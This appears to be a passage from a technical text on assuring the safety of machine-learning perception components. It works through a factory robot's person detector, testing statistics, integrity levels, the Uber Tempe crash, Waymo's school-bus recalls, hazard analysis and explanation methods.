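| After a miss, the next picture is also a miss half the time | 36,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 9 |

The limit for SIL 1 is 0.00001 an hour, and even the first figure is more than three times that. In the second row, 1 in 1,000 is the chance that a new run of misses begins. The overall share of missed pictures only doubles, to about 2 in 1,000, but dangerous events become 250,000 times as frequent.

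The second row is closer to reality. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show the same person in nearly the same posture, so a frozen detector that fails on one will probably fail on the other.

Workers are in view for only a small part of each hour, but the designers should not scale the figures down to allow for this. The risk assessment that led to SIL 2 already accounted for how often workers enter, so scaling the figures down would count the same fact twice.

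*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found a similar effect in simulations of a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

Many systems use a tracker, which stores recent detections, to cover short gaps. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car on the road ahead. The tracker loses the car after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. If the detector missed one picture in ten and the misses were independent, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. If each miss made the next one 90 per cent likely, the probability would be 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5 per cent. A tracker therefore protects very well against scattered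 misses but poorly when the detector cannot recognise a car.

Engineers need an explicit argument linking errors in single images to dangerous events. *The missing link* (2021), which describes a safety case for perception in automated driving, calls for a "linking expression" that uses errors in single images to put an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous sequence. The expression can differ between conditions, since missed detections may be isolated in daylight but occur in long runs at night.

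### How long a test would take

Developers could avoid these assumptions about sequences by counting dangerous failures directly in a long trial. If the failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To support a rate below 10⁻⁶ with 95 per cent confidence, the trial must be so long that a system with exactly that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

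e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3.0/10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours.

For one camera, this would take 342 years and 108 billion pictures. A thousand robots running day and night could do it in about four months, but only if each always had a person in view.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces similar figures from an annex to IEC 61508. The SIL 2 figure is 30 million failure-free hours at 95 per cent confidence, ten times as many, because it is based on the strict end of the band. The SIL 4 figure is 3 billion. The SIL 1 entry is inconsistent, giving 3 million hours at 95 per cent confidence but only 460,000 at 99 per cent, although higher confidence always requires more hours.

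The hours count only under strict conditions. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating critical software, lists three: the software must stay exactly the same, the operating conditions must match those of the intended use, and someone must notice every failure. The last condition is hard for version B to meet because the detector's output doesn't show when it has missed a person. The developers might run version A's scanner alongside the detector and review every case in which the scanner reports an object and the detector reports nobody.

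If one dangerous failure occurs during the trial and the developers leave the detector as it is, they can count the failure and continue, but the required time rises from 3.0 to 4.7 million hours. They will want to correct the detector, however, and the corrected version is a new detector. Retraining can introduce new defects even if the test score stays the same, so they cannot argue, as they could with conventional code, that the change affects only a few lines.

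A change in the surroundings has the same effect, and the developers may not notice it. Test hours with people in vests give little evidence of the failure rate during the month with contractors.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods for carrying some of the evidence from safe operation over to a changed version, provided that assessors can justify their assumptions about how the change affected safety. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a manufacturer introduces vehicles in stages so that the risk stays small at first and safe operation gradually supports stronger predictions. These methods are attractive for learned components because developers retrain them often. However, it is hard to justify the belief that a new version is safer, because a version that performs better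 on average can still have a new weakness.

### The dispute over systematic failures

All of these calculations assign a probability to systematic failures, which many safety engineers think is a mistake. Reliability models often treat software as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials like coin tosses in which the chance of failure is always the same. Daniels and Tudor think this assumption is unwarranted for most programs, because programs store data from earlier runs and the environment they run in keeps changing.

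They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. They would rather rely on sound requirements, formal proof and development standards such as DO-178C. In almost 30 years, they say, no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to that standard failed to implement its requirements.

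Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that the leap-year example shows a badly chosen sample, because a test of a program that depends on the date has to cover the dates on which people will use it. They also point out that the appeal to 30 years of safe flying is itself a vague statistical argument. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise objects that the examples do not meet the conditions for using the model.

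Littlewood and Strigini's best evidence comes from the software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The plant had other protection, so this system was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this requirement. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, which is a realistic number to test.

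Both sides agree that testing cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates in advance. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had shown this with Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's earlier beliefs with new evidence. For an observer without any earlier beliefs, the chance that a program will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

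t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another million is 0.1 per cent. An observer who wants to claim more needs strong beliefs from other sources and has to justify them. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) reduce the dependence on any single belief by calculating the worst result from a collection of them.

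For conventional software, good development practice can supply some of that belief. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that such practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults at all, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. Version B's developers cannot use this argument because they already know that version B misses people, so they have to defend a failure rate.

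The replies are convincing on the principle. Daniels and Tudor accept that the constant probability might be reasonable for a simple interlock without memory, and a frozen detector that judges each picture separately has no memory either. Their point about changing surroundings is harder to answer, and it applies more strongly to detectors than to most programs because nobody can fully list what a detector's output depends on.

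### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to calculate such a rate from the inside. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each cell i: the probability Op_i that an input in operation falls into it, and the probability λ_i that the classifier gets a random input from the cell wrong. The overall probability of an error is then

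λ = Σ Op_i · λ_i.

In a small test problem with 62,500 cells, the classifier's average error over all cells was 0.30 per cent. Weighted by how often inputs fell into each cell, the average was 0.49 per cent, because errors were more common in the cells that received more inputs.

Images have far too many cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues reduce the images to a few features and examine only a sample of cells. They state their assumptions, two of which are hard to accept for a safety function. One is that the data represent actual use, which they admit may not be true because developers often collect equal numbers of each class. The other is that the classifier's most frequent answer is correct in any cell without data. If the data contained no crouching workers, a detector that always overlooked them would therefore count as correct in those cells.

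### Estimates for each situation

Another group, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, has worked on expressing how much an estimate can be trusted. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) examined why the safety of machine learning is so hard to demonstrate. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) proposed separate estimates for each situation in the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work.

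Their method uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, these are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The three add up to 1. With no evidence the uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. Splitting the uncertainty equally between success and failure gives an expected success rate of (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

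Herd and colleagues trained a current object detector on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, and counted how many of the labelled people it found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
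| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure looks precise but shows almost nothing about how well the detector works in fog. Only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. If the detector had missed all of them, the total would have fallen by 0.02 percentage points. With so few cases, the true share detected in these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 44 per cent. When Herd and colleagues recombined the separate estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs, they got the same 65.3 per cent but 21 times the uncertainty.

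The method also helps engineers avoid rash conclusions from tiny samples. The data contained a single truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. A plain success rate would be zero, while subjective logic gives an expected rate of 33 per cent with an uncertainty of 0.67. The result is mainly a sign that engineers need to collect more pictures.

The results depend on sorting the pictures correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to foggy dawns, the estimate for fog rose noticeably, even with small amounts of wrong data. They also acknowledge that misses may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night, and that the method counts missing a nearby pedestrian the same as missing a distant, mostly hidden one. Defining situations more finely would help, but each new condition multiplies their number. Ten conditions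 with three values each make 59,049 situations, most of them with hardly any data. The analysis also leaves out any situation that nobody listed.

All these figures measure the share of people detected in individual images. To relate them to an integrity level, engineers would still have to convert them into dangerous sequences per hour, using a separate formula for each situation.

### Confidence updated in operation

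Estimates made before release can also go out of date. Herd and Heinemann (2026) therefore update confidence in a safety claim while the system runs (*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*). Their example is a car function that recognises roadworks by their traffic cones. Before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66 per cent, so belief in its performance starts at about 0.96. They then add some uncertainty because the test data may have flaws.

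In operation, a monitor checks ten pictures at a time. A picture counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Two violations in ten pictures give new evidence with a belief of 8/12, or 0.67, and a disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.17 each. The method merges this evidence with the existing opinion, then moves part of the belief to disbelief as a penalty for the violations. Confidence therefore drops at once after a violation and recovers slowly.

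In a driving simulator, the method worked as intended. Belief fell during a drive with many violations and rose during one with none. Much uncertainty remained after a short night drive because it provided little evidence.

Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from standard Bayesian statistics so that the method reacts quickly. This makes sense for an alarm, but the result no longer estimates how often the detector fails, so it should not be compared with the limit for SIL 2. The method also assumes that successive groups of ten pictures are independent, although a car that waits beside a half-hidden cone for five seconds may record the same miss in every group. The simulator provides the true position of every cone, but on a real road the monitor would need another source for this information that does not miss the same cones as the detector.

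## How missing use cases are found

Separate estimates for rain and fog help only with situations that somebody has listed. The IET concludes that unlisted situations may be especially hard to identify in a learned component. It points out in its guidance that AI development relies on complete data from the application, whereas conventional development works downwards from requirements. A use case can therefore be missing from the data as well as from the requirements.

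| Missing from | Example in version B | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody has decided whether the robot must stop for an arm that reaches through the fence | A review or a hazard analysis |
| Training data | The requirement covers kneeling workers, but no training picture shows one | A count of the pictures, or a test with a kneeling worker |
| Tests | The training pictures include kneeling workers, but the test set has none | A count of the test pictures, or an accident |

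Testing will often reveal a case that is missing only from the data. However, cases tend to be missing from the requirement, the data and the tests at once, because the same people usually write the requirement and decide which pictures to collect and what to test. Version A has no training data, so a case can be missing only from its specification or its tests.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A typical example is a detector that works exactly as built but misses a pedestrian. The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

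| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A worker in a yellow vest walks in, and the robot stops | Tests have shown that the detector misses visitors without vests |
| **Unknown** | Someone walks in under an umbrella, which nobody has tested, and the robot stops | Someone crawls in to fetch a tool, which nobody has tested, and the robot keeps moving |

Engineers can deal with a known unsafe scenario by changing the design or restricting how the system is used. They have to search for unknown unsafe scenarios, and the standard requires them to continue until the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can count the scenarios still to be found, so deciding when to stop always involves judgement. A scenario can also become unsafe again after an update while engineers still believe it is safe.

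### Why a network shows no gap

Reviewers can check written rules for missing branches. If a program handles red, amber and green lights, a reviewer can ask what it does when the signal is dark. The scanner's rule C1 has two conditions, so reviewers have only four combinations to check.

A network has no branches of this kind. It returns a number for a kneeling worker, a cloud of steam or a lens covered in paint. That number can be high even for inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the output does not show how well the training pictures covered the case.

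Reviewers can find missing combinations of the conditions named in written rules, but they cannot see from the rules that a condition itself is missing, any more than they could from a network. C1's designers never made walking speed a condition, so its rules show no gap where running workers should be covered.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, well away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the car's software had computed. Most of the labels the software assigned came from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances.

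| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
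| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used an object's earlier positions and a "goal", such as following the lane, to predict where the object would go. Each time the object's label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. It therefore kept losing the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road.

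The software never labelled her a pedestrian. That label might not have helped immediately, because the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could predict that they would cross only if it detected them continuously as pedestrians and measured their speed. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

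At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency and then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. By then, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the permitted braking limits, so the software sounded a warning and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

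The operator was supposed to take over in such an emergency but was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's supervision and safety culture.

### Which part of the fault was learned

The classifier was probably a learned component, as was usual in such cars, and the failure began with its changing labels. The steps that turned those labels into a fatal decision look like written design rules: discard the history, assign no goal, wait one second, and do not brake hard merely to soften a crash.

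A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much these rules mattered. The car was allowed to brake at up to 7 m/s², and its deceleration could increase at 5 m/s³. From about 20 m/s, it needed about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. It had detected the woman more than three seconds before it had to start braking.

Even at 1.2 seconds, about 22 m remained. The police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which from 19.3 m/s gives a stopping distance of

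19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 m.

With some delay in the brakes the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

Investigators could trace this because the car had recorded each label, predicted path and action, and people could explain the rules connecting them. Uber changed those rules one by one. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, no longer delayed braking, and braked even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off, now stayed active.

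The labels themselves are much harder to trace to a cause. NTSB's automation report says that the software did not classify the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The cause could be a written rule about location or a classifier trained on few examples of people in the middle of a road. The timeline fits both explanations, which would need different remedies.

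Uber replayed the sensor data through a version of the software from September 2018. It reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The replay is useful evidence about one known case, but it does not show how the software would treat someone pushing a wheelchair. The new version also contained other changes, so the replay does not show which change made the difference.

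### Waymo and the school buses

In Tempe, the design had left out a whole class of behaviour. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, were already meant to stop for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but some drove on. Waymo explained why in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

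The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour before. The tests had missed how the feature and the new predictions would interact in a well-known situation.

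Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. A media report about that incident led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation, described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

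Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the correction. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. The district recorded five between 5 November, when Waymo announced the correction, and 20 November, though some of those cars may not yet have received the update. In early December, it lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and it recorded two or three more violations afterwards.

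Correcting the rule about blocking buses could not have prevented one later incident, which had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports in its preliminary findings that on 12 January 2026 a car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

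The regulator opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The regulator will examine what caused the incidents and whether the remedy was adequate, and has not reached a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

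Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* raises a serious objection to Waymo's original explanation: in many of the videos, the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, so they could not have been moving off to clear the road. Waymo's account plausibly explains some of the incidents, but the later ones suggest that there were other causes too.

Koopman also argues that the cars do worse than human drivers, because the district recorded 24 violations for about 200 Waymo cars, while only about 1 per cent of local drivers were caught. That comparison is weaker, since a robotaxi drives far more than a private car and meets more buses. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a bus.

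Koopman mainly proposes that Waymo should have placed stopped school buses outside the operational design domain until it had a proven solution. Waymo imposed similar restrictions for two other problems in 2026, according to NHTSA recall notices. It tightened its weather limits because its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, and it restricted motorway driving because they could enter closed construction zones at speed. School buses are harder to avoid, but districts know their routes and times, and Austin had asked Waymo to stop driving during those hours.

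### Hazard analysis

Engineers can look for missing cases before anyone drives the car or starts the robot. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins with the accidents to prevent and a diagram of who or what controls what. Analysts then ask how each control action could be unsafe. For version B's "stop" command, they might give these answers.

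| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What if the command does not come? | The detector misses a person, and the arm keeps moving |
| What if it comes when stopping is dangerous? | The arm stops while it is pressing a worker against the conveyor |
| What if it comes too late? | The computer is overloaded and checks pictures slowly |
| What if it ends too soon? | A worker kneels behind a box, the detector loses them, and the arm restarts |

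Finally, analysts look for the causes of each unsafe action and write requirements to prevent them. The last question in the table covers the Waymo hazard, in which a car stops for a bus but ends its stop too soon. Analysts can therefore find such a hazard without any knowledge of the software.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, instead applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each quantity in a design. Applying "other than" to the label in Uber's software raises the question of what happens if the label is wrong or keeps changing. An analyst who followed that question into the path prediction would have found the discarded history. That is easy to see in hindsight, but a real study produces hundreds of such questions.

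For a learned component, both methods are much better at finding effects than causes. It is easy to write down "the detector misses a person". Working out which people it might miss is harder, because the guide words do not include specific causes such as yellow vests or an invisible pattern in the pixels. If the analysis stops at "insufficient training data", the developers still do not know which pictures to collect.

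*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites Tempe as a notable case of inadequate safety requirements. It describes SACE, an eight-stage process for autonomous systems in which engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios within it and then derive requirements. A situation missing from the operating context can therefore easily be missing from the scenarios and requirements too. The paper also finds that little work has tried to derive requirements for learned components systematically, with a traceable link to those of the whole system.

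### Coverage of the operational design domain

Another approach is to divide the stated operating conditions into factors, such as light, posture and clothing, and count the data and tests for each combination. Even ten factors with three values each give too many combinations to test. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values, which takes only about 15 well-chosen situations because each situation covers 45 pairs.

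Covering every pair of values finds many faults that depend on one or two factors, but it can miss faults that depend on three. In the earlier example of a helmet, a trolley wheel and wire mesh, the network handled any two of the features together but failed when all three were present. Covering every group of three values takes more tests and can still miss faults that depend on four.

The choice of factors is a bigger limitation. Uber had restricted its tests in Tempe to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and most kinds of weather, but allowed them in any light. The crash happened within these limits. A table of roads, speeds, weather and light could have been full without including anyone crossing between crosswalks.

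Someone who watched the road might have added that factor. The central reservation had signs telling people not to cross there and a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians along that stretch in one day, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

Coverage figures also depend on people sorting situations consistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time. If "partly hidden" means something different to each annotator, a full cell in the table may contain few of the pictures that belong there.

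In operation, the system must also detect when it has left its domain. The National Academies report points out that a detector for fog or darkness may be a learned component too, in which case it will also make errors. The report adds that many systems work in open worlds, where new kinds of objects appear even within the stated conditions.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to detect such novelties while the system is running. In a common version, developers record the network's internal codes for the training pictures. A monitor then measures how far each new picture's code is from the nearest recorded ones. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the picture, and the system needs a safe response, such as stopping the robot.

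In the two-input detector, a monitor can find a missing use case by measuring how far a picture's code is from the codes of the training pictures. The first number in a code stands for human shape and the second for yellow patch. The training pictures have only two codes, (1, 2) for a worker in a vest and (0, 0) for an empty floor. A visitor without a vest has the code (1, 0), which is at a distance of 1 from the nearest training code, (0, 0). This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the monitor rejects the picture and the robot stops.

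Suppose training produced a network that computes only the yellow patch, which was enough to get every training picture right. The visitor's code is then 0, the same as for an empty floor, so the distance is zero and the monitor accepts the picture. National Academies gives this as the general weakness of novelty detection. Networks learn only what they need for the training task, so they may not represent the property that makes a new object new. More varied training data helps, but it cannot guarantee that every such property is represented.

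Results depend heavily on how unusual the new inputs are. In the 2023 edition of OpenOOD, a standard comparison based on photographs, the best methods that needed no retraining gave an unfamiliar picture a higher novelty score than a familiar one in roughly 80 per cent of pairs when the new classes resembled the old ones, and in about 95 per cent when they were very different. These figures are three years old and are weak evidence of how well a method will work in a particular factory, but there too, new inputs that resemble the training pictures, such as a worker in an orange vest, are harder to detect.

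False alarms limit how strict the threshold can be. If the monitor rejects 5 per cent of familiar pictures, a camera taking 10 pictures a second will produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. The developers could require several rejections in a row, but this delays the response to a real novelty. The monitor also cannot separate important novelties from unimportant ones, since a new poster on the wall may be further from the training data than a kneeling worker.

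### Field monitoring

Some missing use cases will be found only after deployment. Field monitoring needs a record of what happened, some sign that a particular event was wrong, and people to investigate it. Uber's operators could tag unusual events on a tablet, and the examples of events worth tagging included a stopped school bus, but tagging helps only if the operator notices the event.

Waymo's monitoring worked, but not fast enough. It recorded the first known event, and engineers found the cause within weeks after the rate of such events increased. Cameras on Austin's buses then supplied evidence that did not depend on the cars' perception. In a city without such cameras, an encounter could go unreported if the car failed to recognise the bus.

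Monitoring also exposes people to the hazard while the evidence accumulates, and each update makes the earlier results less relevant.

### Estimating how much is still missing

Although nobody can list the unseen situations, it is possible to estimate how often they will occur. The method goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If N recorded encounters include n₁ types of situation that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about

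n₁ / N.

If the developers of version B sort 10,000 recorded encounters into types and find 20 types that occurred only once, the estimate is 20/10,000, or 0.2 per cent. Each of those 20 encounters would have looked new to someone who had seen the other 9,999. The rest would not, because their types occurred more than once.

With so few single cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could easily be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.3 per cent. The estimate also assumes that the next encounter comes from the same source as the recorded ones, which is no longer true when contractors arrive or the factory changes its vests. It further assumes that encounters are independent, so ten pictures of the same kneeling worker should count as one encounter.

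The developers must also decide what counts as a type. If they separate kneeling workers by clothing, position and light instead of grouping them together, they will find many more single cases, and the estimate will rise although the factory has not changed. The count also excludes any type that the recording system cannot detect. If version B's own detector is used to select which pictures to keep, the estimate will leave out the people it misses.

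The formula does not include severity. The estimate is 0.2 per cent whether the 20 single cases are all trolleys in unusual colours or one of them is a worker lying unconscious on the floor.

To compare this figure with an integrity level, the developers would need to know what share of new types is dangerous. Suppose the robot meets one situation a minute while someone is in view. If 0.2 per cent of these are new, it meets 0.12 new situations an hour. To stay below the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, it would have to fail dangerously in fewer than one in 120,000 new situations.

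A record of past accidents may not supply that share. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two, a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary test car. In one of the remaining two, the test car struck a bent post beside a cycle lane, and in the other it struck a parked car.

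## What explanation methods can and cannot establish

Even with an estimate of how often version B will encounter something new, engineers would have to know what rule the detector follows to predict what the robot will do then. Explanation methods are meant to recover such rules from a finished network, or at least the reasons for a single output. If they worked well enough, they could restore part of the link between behaviour and safety function.

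### What an assessor needs

Suppose developers show a safety assessor a picture with a worker's outline highlighted in red and say the detector used those pixels. The assessor needs to know whether this explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the output and isn't merely plausible. The assessor also needs to know whether it holds for every input the safety function may receive or only for this picture, and whether it is stated in the terms of the requirement, such as "person" and "2 m".

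Version A's rule C1 does well on all three counts. The line of code is what runs, it applies to every scan, and a short argument connects the distances in the rule with people.

In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results. The right timing and level of detail depend on who needs the information, so EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability.

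| | Development and post-operational explainability | Operational explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Engineers, certification authorities, safety investigators | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other users |
| Purpose | Find errors and bias, support approval, investigate accidents | Understand and anticipate what the system does |
| Detail | The inner workings of the model | Whatever suits the task at hand |

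For development, EASA wants explanations to strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. The last is the most demanding because it requires a claim about all inputs. In the paper, EASA lists saliency maps and several other techniques only as illustrations, and expects research to produce better ones. It also says explainability is impractical unless developers have first gained confidence in the model through its data, training and tests.

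### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel by how much it seems to matter for the output. The simplest kind uses derivatives, as training does, but takes them with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. If S is the detector's score and x_i is the brightness of pixel i, the map shows ∂S/∂x_i, which is large where a slight change in brightness would change the score a lot.

An explanation depends on the method as well as on the detector. For the two-input detector with score = 2s + 4v − 5, the derivatives are 2 for the human shape and 4 for the yellow patch, whatever the input. A map of these derivatives would mark the patch as more important even for a visitor without a vest. Some methods therefore multiply each derivative by its input. For a worker in a vest, this gives 2 for the shape and 8 for the patch, and for the visitor it gives 2 and 0.

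A neat, convincing outline of an object is weak evidence that a saliency map explains what a network has learned, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map each time. If a map explains what the network has learned, randomising the weights should change it greatly.

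Maps of plain derivatives changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to mark coarse regions. Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative derivatives on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers they randomised. With other methods, the signs of the values became unrelated to the original signs, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture.

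A second test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced very similar pictures.

An assessor who saw such a map for version B might therefore find the worker's outline in it even if the detector's weights were random. Passing the test is also only a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of its image classifier change strongly when the weights do, and interprets this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees. The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still misrepresent how the weights produce the classification.

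*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks like version B's. The dangerous error for a detector is failing to draw a box around a person, which leaves the method no output to explain. Engineers can instead apply the method to the low score at the place where the person stood. Even then, if the map highlights the torso, the detector could be responding to the torso or to a vest.

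### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. For an explanation, the players are the n inputs and the winnings are the model's output. Each input receives

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. In SHAP, the best-known program of this kind, v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the rest vary. The formula thus measures how much the average changes when input i joins the known ones, over all the orders in which that can happen.

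Suppose that human shapes and yellow patches each appear in half of the two-input detector's pictures, independently of each other. For a worker in a vest, the average score is 0 with neither input known, 1 with only the shape known, 4 with only the patch known, and 5 with both known. The method attributes ½(1 − 0) + ½(5 − 4) = 1 to the shape and ½(4 − 0) + ½(5 − 1) = 4 to the patch. It works well here because it shows that the detector depends mostly on the vest.

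A small change to the model gives a very different result. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses an example with two yes-or-no inputs, renamed here for the robot.

| Human shape | Vest | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

For a worker in a vest, the output is 1, and the vest makes no difference when the human shape is present. But the average output is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with the shape known, 1.25 with the vest known and 1 with both known. The shape's attribution is therefore ½(0.25) + ½(−0.25) = 0, and the vest's is ½(0.5) + ½(0) = 0.25. An engineer who read these values as importance would conclude that only the vest mattered.

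Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs for cases where an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one. They call an input irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the answer. In 61.72 per cent of the functions, this happened for at least one prediction. By their counts, it happened in about 10 per cent of individual predictions, and an irrelevant input ranked first in only 0.16 per cent.

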